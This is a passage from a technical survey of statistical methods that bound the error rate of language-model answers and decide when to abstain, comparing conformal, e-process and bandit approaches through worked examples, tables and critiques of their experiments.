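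The second experiment did use conformal policy control. A model chose which records to learn from next in three data sets, on robot arms, wing-section noise and healthcare use. An artificial constraint made some records infeasible, and the model tended to choose these because it favoured uncertain cases. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at its target of 20% while prediction errors fell. The controlled policy sometimes ended with more accurate predictions than the uncontrolled one, perhaps because it wasted fewer choices on infeasible records.

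In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates biomolecular design. Repeated rounds of training taught it to prefer sequences with higher scores. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Conformal policy control kept the infeasible share close to the chosen limit, and with limits above 60%, the search did slightly better than without control. Limits that high are suitable when a failed proposal wastes one evaluation, but the company's staff could not use a system that was wrong so often. None of the three experiments tested a language model that chooses between answering a factual question and abstaining.

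### Sampling from the answers that score well

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, also use answers from an old policy to choose a new one, but their new policy is the original model restricted to answers whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$, so it needs no training. The score is the product of an outside model's confidence in each claim, given the claims before it. When an answer scores below $\tau$, the system draws another complete answer, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deletes only the doubtful claims.

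For some questions, the model may never produce an answer that passes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add abstention as an extra response with probability $\beta$ and let it pass every threshold. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the cap in conformal policy control, where a larger value moves the system further from its safe policy. Here a larger value makes the system abstain more often. (Angelopoulos uses the same letter for the stability of his threshold rule.)

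If a share $s$ of the model's own answers passes, the system abstains with probability

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)s}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the system abstains with probability 18% when half of the answers pass and 69% when only 5% do. It therefore abstains mainly on questions where few of the model's answers score highly. An abstention has a loss of 0, so the method controls joint risk.

The denominator $Z$ in this formula is the total probability of all answers that pass. If the operator knew $Z$ for every question and threshold, they could give each passing calibration answer the importance weight $1/Z$. Two adjustments would then give a finite-sample guarantee. First, the weighted loss has to be monotone in the threshold, but $1/Z$ grows as the threshold rises. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore fix each answer's weight at its value when the threshold equals that answer's own score.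 This can only overstate the loss. As the threshold rises, the adjusted loss stays constant until the answer no longer passes, then drops to 0.

Second, the rule has to allow for the new question. Since $Z$ is never below $\beta$, no weight exceeds $1/\beta$, and the correction is

$$\frac{1}{\beta(n+1)}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$ and $n=500$, this is about 0.04, or 4 percentage points of a 10% target. With the company's 200 questions, it would be 9.95 points, which leaves almost no room for observed errors.

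### From known to estimated probabilities

Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly for a language model, so the practical rule draws $M$ answers to each calibration question and has all of them marked. Let $\hat s$ be the share of these answers that passes and $\hat e$ the share that passes and is wrong. The estimated risk for the question is

$$\hat H(\tau)=\frac{(1-\beta)\,\hat e}{\beta+(1-\beta)\,\hat s}.$$

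Suppose five of the company's ten answers to a question pass, and two of those five are wrong. With $\beta=0.1$, the estimated risk is 0.18/0.55, or 33%. A slightly higher threshold that removes two of the correct answers raises the estimate to 0.18/0.37, or 49%. The rule assigns each threshold the highest estimated risk at that threshold or any stricter one, so that the assigned risk never increases as the threshold rises. The lower threshold therefore also gets at least 49%.

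Conformal risk control can then be applied to these values, one per question, much as it was to the averaged joint losses of repeated answers. No value exceeds 1, so the correction is only $1/(n+1)$, which is half a percentage point for the company. The larger correction, with $\beta$ in the denominator, applies to the idealised rule.

The finite-sample guarantee covers a system that draws $M$ answers to each new question, scores them all, and then either abstains or releases one of the passing answers at random, with the probabilities used in calibration. It does not cover a system that keeps drawing from the full model until an answer passes, even with the same threshold.

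The difference can be large when passing answers are rare. Suppose 2% of the model's answers to a question pass and all of these are wrong. With $\beta=0.1$, a system that keeps drawing gives a wrong answer 15% of the time. A system limited to ten draws has an 82% chance of finding no passing answer and abstaining, and it gives a wrong answer about 9% of the time overall. The calibration data reflect the 9% rate, so they understate the risk of unlimited drawing on such questions.

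Emmenegger and colleagues prove that this difference disappears as $M$ grows. Their proof multiplies the errors in the estimated shares $\hat e$ and $\hat s$ by factors of 9 and 81 when $\beta=0.1$, so it gives no useful bound for 20 answers per question. An operator who needs the finite-sample guarantee should therefore use the same limited set of draws in practice as in calibration.

### Biographies and mathematics

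They tested the method with Llama 3.3 70B on 682 short biographies and 500 mathematics problems, with 20 sampled answers to each and $\beta=0.1$. GPT-4o supplied the scores, and GPT-5.4 labelled the claims, using the relevant Wikipedia article for the biographies. Over 10 random splits, both the new method and their version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept the average risk within its limit at every level tested.

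The methods differed more in how useful their answers were. In the mathematics test, the filter often deleted steps that the rest of a solution needed. Once the required share of error-free outputs reached 60%, it very often produced incomplete solutions. Posterior sampling lost fewer solutions. Among the problems it answered, the share with a complete and correct solution rose as the required share of error-free outputs increased.

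When posterior sampling released a biography, GPT-5.4 rated it as more complete and helpful than the filtered version at strict targets. When the average included refusals, the filter scored higher, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily edited biography above a refusal. No people rated the biographies, so it is unclear whether readers would agree. Both methods met their limits on joint risk, but the biographies released by posterior sampling were slightly less likely to be free of errors than the filtered ones, which is a disadvantage for a company concerned with selective risk.

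In a further test, Emmenegger and colleagues let the system draw up to 50 times from the full model instead of choosing among 20 stored answers. They first, pessimistically, counted a question as answered wrongly if all 50 draws failed. The risk then exceeded strict limits when $\beta$ was very small, but stayed within them when $\beta$ was 0.1 or 0.2. When the system instead abstained after 50 failed draws, the risk stayed within its limit for every $\beta$ they tried.

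## Policies updated in use and feedback only on released answers (2025 to 2026)

Suppose the company retrains its model every night on the day's complaints. Conformal policy control can limit how far one new policy moves from a safe one, but the next version is running before experts have marked a sample of that policy's answers. Staff also report errors only in answers they have seen. In this setting, a useful bound has to hold throughout the stream of questions, even though the policy, the threshold and the choice of which answers get labels all depend on earlier results.

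### Steering towards a long-run average

In 2021 Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which makes no assumption about how the data arise. For each question $t$, the method computes its prediction set at a working error level $\alpha_t$ instead of the target $\alpha$. Once the correct answer is known, it updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

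where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.005$, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005.

The bound follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ questions, the level has changed by $\gamma$ times the difference between $\alpha T$ and the number of misses. It can't fall below $-\gamma$, because at a level of 0 or less the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. If the level starts at 10%, the number of misses is therefore at most

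$$0.1\,T+\frac{0.1+0.005}{0.005}=0.1\,T+21.$$

This holds for every sequence of questions and answers, so the company may change its policy as often as it likes. After 10,000 questions, the miss rate is at most 10.2%, but the first 100 questions may contain up to 31 misses. An easy period also raises the working level, which allows more misses later. If the level has risen to 50%, the next bad stretch can contain up to 101 more misses than the 10% rate would allow.

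The update also requires the correct answer to every question, and the bound covers misses over all questions, so it doesn't limit selective risk.

### Evidence that an operator may check at any time

An e-process can support a stronger guarantee. It is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, like the wealth of a gambler who bets against that hypothesis, starting with 1 and never going into debt. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. For example, if the gambler plans to stop on reaching 300, the expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 300 is at most 1/300, however long the game lasts. Bounds built on this inequality are therefore anytime guarantees.

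Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use this to choose a threshold from a stream of independent observations. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that the risk is at or above the target. Let $L_i$ be the loss on question $i$ at that threshold, for example 1 if the system would release a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The evidence after $n$ questions is

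$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+b_i(\alpha-L_i)\bigr),$$

where the operator fixes the bet $b_i$ before seeing the $i$-th label. The operator works down from the strictest threshold for as long as the evidence has reached $1/\delta$. The risk must fall as the threshold rises, so the procedure can reach an unsafe threshold only by passing the borderline one. It therefore needs no correction for the number of thresholds.

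For a 10% target and 95% confidence, the evidence has to reach 20. With the largest allowed bet, $1/0.9$, this takes 29 questions without an error, the same minimum as for the exact binomial test. But a single error at that bet would reduce the evidence to zero, so a cautious operator bets less.

The company may not want to pay for a label on every question. Xu and colleagues let the operator request the $i$-th label with a known probability $q_i$, which may depend on the question and on earlier results. The loss counts as $L_i/q_i$ if the operator obtains the label and as 0 otherwise. A labeled error that had a 20% chance of being labeled counts as five errors, which makes the loss correct on average. Because a single loss can now be larger, the operator must bet less. If every question has a 20% chance of being labeled, reaching 20 takes at least 149 questions without an observed error,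 but only about 30 of them need labels. Xu and colleagues also show how to reduce the variance by subtracting a prediction of the loss.

The method assumes the questions, answers and marks come from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover nightly retraining. With the loss above, it bounds joint risk rather than selective risk.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026) change both these features in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical model, updates it weekly on local cases, and has agreed that at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check. They call the checking program the verifier.

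For each threshold on a fixed grid, the method computes an increment for every new answer. With $\alpha=0.1$, the increment is

- 0 if the answer doesn't pass the threshold,
- $-0.1$ if it passes and the verifier accepts it,
- $0.9$ if it passes and the verifier rejects it.

The evidence at that threshold is multiplied by $1 - \text{bet}\times\text{increment}$. With a bet of 0.5, a correct answer multiplies it by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is $0.9\times1.05+0.1\times0.55=1$, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. Answers that don't pass leave the evidence unchanged, so the test is of selective risk, the error rate among answers that pass.

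With 15 thresholds and a total failure probability of 5%, the evidence for each threshold has to reach $15/0.05=300$ before the method certifies it. This takes 117 correct answers in a row, since $1.05^{117}\approx301$. Each error cancels the evidence from about 12 correct answers. The system releases answers at the most permissive certified threshold, and abstains on everything if no threshold is certified.

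The policy can change from one answer to the next without invalidating the e-process, because each factor needs an average of at most 1 only under the policy in force at that moment. For each answer, the operator has to fix the policy, the score and the bet before seeing the verdict. Using an answer's own verdict to decide whether to release it would invalidate the test.

### How large the bets should be

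The choice of bet determines how many answers certification takes. If $r$ is the true error rate among passing answers, the fixed bet that makes the evidence grow fastest is

$$b^*=\frac{\alpha-r}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Because $r$ is unknown, Khosravi and Huo replace $\alpha-r$ with the margin observed so far, but they divide it by $(1-\alpha)^2$. For a target of 10%, the divisor is 0.81 instead of 0.09, so the bets are about nine times too small. The table shows roughly how many passing answers it takes to reach 300.

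| True error rate | Bet of 0.5 | Best fixed bet | Khosravi and Huo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 117 | 55 | 465 |
| 2% | 160 | 110 | 730 |
| 5% | 350 | 340 | 1,900 |
| 9% | usually never | 10,000 | 49,000 |

Khosravi and Huo prove that the number of answers their rule requires grows with the inverse square of the margin, which is the best possible rate. That result ignores constant factors, which here multiply the number of answers by five or more. In a simulated comparison with a 10% risk target, the method released only 12.5% to 21.4% of answers, with a selective risk of 1.7% to 3.4%. Khosravi and Huo present the low risk as an advantage over a competing method, but it also means that much of the permitted risk went unused.

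### What the certificate assumes

The evidence counts against the hypothesis that a threshold has been unsafe throughout, but it does not show that the threshold is safe now. Suppose the model makes errors on 1% of passing answers for a month and the method certifies the threshold. If an update then raises the error rate to 20%, the basic version of the method does not withdraw the certificate.

Khosravi and Huo assume that a threshold stays safe once it has become safe, or that its risk drifts only within a declared allowance. They also assume that risk rises as the threshold becomes more permissive. They try to ensure this by fitting a rising curve to the scores on held-out answers, but the fit doesn't guarantee that risk will rise this way on new answers, and retraining may change the relation.

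A second version deletes all certificates at preset times and starts again. Later periods get a smaller share of the failure probability, so the evidence must reach about 490 in the first period and 49,000 in the tenth. With a bet of 0.5, reaching these levels takes 128 and 222 correct answers in a row, respectively. After each reset, the system releases nothing until it has a new certificate. Khosravi and Huo estimate that this takes 100 to 400 rounds.

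Their own training run shows why resets matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in eight rounds, and the most permissive safe threshold fell three times. They estimate the total drift at 0.40 and consider it small because it is bounded. But if the operator treated the whole run as one period without a reset, their theorem would add those 40 percentage points to the 40% target.

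Even without drift, the theorem doesn't promise that the share of wrong answers among those released never exceeds $\alpha$. No method that releases answers could promise this, because if the first released answer is wrong, the share is 100%. The bound is instead

$$\text{observed selective risk}\le\alpha+\text{drift allowance}+\text{slack},$$

where the slack shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers. It holds at all times at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For a sense of scale, Hoeffding's inequality gives a slack of 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 released answers at 95% confidence, and that is for a single moment chosen in advance. The hospital in the example could therefore not use the theorem to certify its 5% contract from the first day.

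The guarantee also covers only the verifier's verdict, and an answer that passes can still be wrong. For example, a program that checks dosages won't detect a wrong diagnosis. If a verifier is quick and inexpensive, the operator can more simply run it before release and withhold every answer that fails. The exact-match check in the experiments took 59 microseconds. The method is more useful when verdicts arrive after release, as the company's expert marks do.

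### Experiments on replayed streams

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on multiple-choice, numerical and other questions with known answers. The score was mainly the agreement among five sampled answers. They counted a violation if the share of released answers that were wrong crossed the limit at any time after the first 500 releases.

| Test | Streams | Violations | No answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
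| Eight benchmarks, six targets each | 480 | 0 | 15 of 48 combinations |
| Five models trained during the test | 100 | 0 | none at the main targets |
| Sixteen unfavourable question orders | 160 | 0 | 9 of 16 orders |

On MedQA's medical exam questions, the model was wrong on 31.5% of all questions. With a risk target of 20%, the method answered 39% of them and was wrong on 11% of those it answered. With a target of 10%, it released no answers on five of the eight benchmarks. Khosravi and Huo's results for the unfavourable orders contradict their claim that only this method satisfied the risk bound and kept answering in every setting.

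Each benchmark stream also repeated the same 565 to 2,880 questions 30 times in shuffled order, so the method could gather far more evidence than it would from seeing each question once. The training test produced 10,300 new answers, which Khosravi and Huo then shuffled and replayed. Shuffling appears to mix answers from before and after each update, which would remove much of the drift that the test was meant to include. In one of the five cases, the 30% target was higher than the model's error rate of 28.5%, so the system could have met it on average without abstaining.

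The violation counts for the mathematics model are hard to interpret. With a target of 40%, the method's observed risk reached 57.7% in at least one run after the first 500 releases. Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because their criterion in this test allows for the slack. With a fixed threshold, the observed risk never exceeded 44.4%, yet they counted violations in 12 of 20 runs.

Adaptive conformal inference violated the limit in most of the tests, but this is little evidence against its own guarantee, because the tests measured selective risk and the method is designed to control joint risk. On health-exam questions with a 20% target, it answered 84.5% of questions and got 24.0% of those answers wrong, for a joint risk of 20.3%, close to the target. A version of the method by Xu and colleagues also kept joint risk low on MedQA, at 12.8%, with a selective risk of 20.6%. CoFact, which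 corrects for a shift in the questions, released no answers in the three tests that included it.

Learn Then Test had no violations in the four newer training tests, but it answered only 14% to 62% of questions, compared with 52% to 91% for Conformal Selective Acting. Part of this difference comes from the data, because Learn Then Test set its threshold once, on held-out answers, while Conformal Selective Acting received a verdict on every answer in the stream.

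### Errors that released answers cannot reveal

Conformal Selective Acting requires correctness labels for withheld answers as well as released ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the company releases 120 of 200 answers and gets labels only for those. These labels would be the same whether the 80 withheld answers were all correct or all wrong.

The company gets feedback only on released answers. It can compare those that score above 0.8 with the rest, so it has the labels it needs to raise its threshold but not to lower it. After an unlucky month, it may raise the threshold to 0.8 and stop getting feedback on answers that score between 0.7 and 0.8. If a later update makes those answers reliable, the company won't find out. If this happens repeatedly over many months, the system can end up answering very little, even though the model has improved.

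Khosravi and Huo note that if the verifier runs only on released answers, their method stays valid but can't certify a more permissive threshold. From a cold start, the system has no certificate, so it releases nothing, receives no labels and never gets a certificate. The operator therefore has to start with labelled calibration answers.

The company can solve this problem by labeling some withheld answers at random. It could release 5% of them, or 4 of the 80. If 40% of withheld answers are wrong, this raises the selective risk from 10% to about 11%. Alternatively, experts could mark those four answers without releasing them, which leaves the selective risk unchanged. In both cases, the company knows the probability of a label and can weight each error accordingly, as Xu and colleagues do.

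Khosravi and Huo tested random checks on 200 mathematics problems in 20 runs of 2,000 rounds each, with a target of 40%.

| Share of answers checked | First certificate after | Answer rate | Average risk | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 rounds | 93% | 31% | 1 |
| 50% | 138 rounds | 86% | 29% | 3 |
| 20% | 312 rounds | 71% | 25% | 6 |
| 10% | 705 rounds | 47% | 18% | 6 |

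The first certificate took about 70 checks in three of the four cases and slightly fewer in the other, so random checking wasted few labels. But the checks took time, during which the system abstained. The average risk stayed below the target, but more runs had a period when the risk was above it.

In *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in medicine, where a doctor observes only the outcome of the treatment chosen. Their method assigns some patients at random and counts the resulting errors against its target. It controls the expected share of wrongly treated patients asymptotically, if patients arrive independently from an unchanging distribution. The company could not rely on this guarantee while the policy is changing, but the work shows that errors from random exploration belong in the error count.

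### Thresholds as slot machines

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that needs labels only on released answers. It treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem. In each round of a bandit problem, a player chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the result of that choice. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single arm in hindsight. Here each threshold is an arm, and the system draws one at random for each question, favouring thresholds that have done well.

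Their loss penalises both errors and abstentions. With a large weight $W$ on errors, the loss for each outcome is

$$\text{right answer: }0,\qquad \text{wrong answer: }\frac{W}{1+W},\qquad \text{abstention: }\frac{1+W\alpha}{1+W}.$$

For a 10% target and a large $W$, these values are close to 0, 1 and 0.1. They nearly match the loss that Angelopoulos used to turn a limit on selective risk into a limit on an average.

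The step from regret to selective risk needs only a comparison with the threshold that always abstains. Let $V$ be the number of wrong released answers minus $\alpha$ times the number released. If $V$ is at most 0, the target is met. Suppose the system abstains $A$ times in $T$ questions and has regret $R$. Multiplied by $1+W$, its total loss is $A+W(V+\alpha T)$, while the loss from always abstaining would be $T+W\alpha T$. The system's loss can exceed this by at most $(1+W)R$, which gives

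$$V\le\frac{T-A}{W}+\frac{1+W}{W}\,R .$$

If $W=\sqrt T$ and the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, then both terms also grow no faster than $\sqrt T$. The excess risk per released answer then shrinks towards zero as long as the system keeps answering a fixed share of questions.

### What one answer reveals about other thresholds

An ordinary bandit algorithm learns only about the arm it chose, so it learns slowly when the arms are 1,000 thresholds. Lee and colleagues use the fact that many thresholds lead to the same decision. Suppose the system draws a threshold of 0.7 and releases an answer with a score of 0.75. Every threshold up to 0.75 would have released the same answer, so one complaint gives the loss for all of them. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking and name their algorithm ExAUL.

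When the system abstains, it learns only the loss of thresholds that would also have abstained, and that loss doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. To learn about low-scoring answers, it must occasionally draw a low threshold and release one. If it releases answers with a score of 0.6 only 10% of the time, each error among them is given a weight of about ten. A small constant in the denominator of the weights keeps them from becoming too large.

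Unlocking removes a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 32, from the bound on regret. The proof holds even if someone chooses each question and correct answer based on all earlier decisions, as long as they can't see the threshold drawn for the current question. It also covers a model that changes between questions, because it allows any sequence of losses.

The guarantee still takes many questions to become useful. For 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and an answer rate of 60%, Lee and colleagues' theorem allows the selective risk to exceed its target by about

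- 21 percentage points after 10,000 questions,
- 12 points after 30,000,
- 7 points after 100,000,
- 2 points after a million.

The operator also has to choose the stream's length in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it. The bound applies at the end of that stream, so errors may bunch earlier.

### Tests with simulated users

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback in place of real users by comparing each answer with the reference. Its marks agreed with human marks on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. This feedback is probably better than a company would get from staff, who don't have the right answer in front of them.

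When the stream switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the selective risk of the ordinary bandit algorithm rose sharply, while ExAUL kept it under control. The risk still depended on the mix of questions. In streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% target, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions, the harder set, and 13.8% when four-fifths did. The theorem allows an excess this large even after 60,000 questions. Across all the mixed streams, the risk was 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, so meeting the overall target partly depended on having enough easy questions.

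In another test, a language model was given ExAUL's past decisions and chose questions meant to make ExAUL fail. At first it chose only hard questions, but ExAUL responded by abstaining, which limited further errors. It then mixed hard questions on which the answering model was overconfident with easy ones on which the answering model was underconfident. ExAUL still kept the selective risk below the 20% target. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, the risk fell steadily to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention.

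### Labels only on withheld answers

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies the opposite arrangement, in which only abstaining reveals the correct label. In its example, a small device either classifies an input itself or abstains by sending it to a large, accurate model on a server, which supplies the label. In the company's case, an expert would research every withheld question, but staff would never complain about a released answer.

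Their algorithm begins with $N$ candidate rules, each of which may answer or abstain. It removes a rule as soon as a label shows that the rule would have been wrong. If the remaining rules all agree, it follows them. Otherwise, it abstains with a small probability $p$ to get a label and follows one of the answering rules the rest of the time. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{errors}\le\frac{9N\log(2N/\delta)}{p},$$

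and the number of abstentions exceeds that of the best error-free rule by about $pT$ at most. Doubling $p$ halves the bound on errors and doubles the one on extra abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve both growth rates at once.

An error-free rule is a poor comparison for a language model. If the model sometimes repeats a false claim in every sample, even the strictest agreement threshold makes errors, and the only error-free threshold may be the one that always abstains. In that case, the bound on extra abstentions would not limit how often the method abstains.

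Gangrade and colleagues contrast their setting with a 2018 study by Cortes and colleagues, in which labels arrive only for released answers. That study combines errors and a fixed penalty per abstention in a single loss, so it doesn't enforce a separate limit on selective risk.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani studied semi-bandit feedback for prediction sets in 2024. The learner receives the correct answer only if the set contains it, as when a user can point to the right document only if it is among the search results. If the set misses the correct answer, the feedback shows that it lies beyond the cut-off but not how far. This feedback is more informative than a complaint about a single answer, which reveals neither the right answer nor its score. It is also a reason to start with large sets and shrink them slowly. They assume the data are independent draws from one distribution, so their result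 doesn't cover a changing policy.

### Comparing the guarantees

The methods differ most in which answers need labels and how much the policy may change.

| Method | When the bound applies | What it limits | Labels needed | Changes of policy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | At any time, but tight only in the long run | Misses over all questions | All questions | Any |
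| Xu and colleagues | At any time | Joint risk | Random sample of all questions | None |
| Khosravi and Huo | At any time, with slack | Selective risk, as judged by the verifier | All answers or a random sample | Between answers, if certified thresholds stay safe |
| Lee and colleagues | At the end of a stream of preset length | Selective risk | Released answers | Any between questions |
| Gangrade and colleagues | At the end of a stream of preset length | Errors and extra abstentions | Withheld answers | None to the candidate rules |

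Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use randomly sampled labels to trigger an emergency stop rather than to set a threshold. Their system samples labels uniformly from a recent window of predictions and computes an upper bound on the error rate that is valid at all times. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system abstains or hands over to people until retraining or a return to an earlier version brings the risk down. The bound covers all predictions in the window, whether or not they were released. A company whose model is wrong on 30% of questions but only 5% of released answers would therefore exceed a 10% limit, although its staff see few errors. To monitor selective risk, it would have to sample from released answers only.

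If the company receives 200 questions a week, ExAUL would take almost ten years to reach 100,000 questions, and its guaranteed selective risk would still be about 17%, against a target of 10%. If experts checked a random tenth of the 80 answers withheld each week, they would mark about eight. As long as staff reliably report errors in released answers, an e-process could use those marks to test lower thresholds as well.
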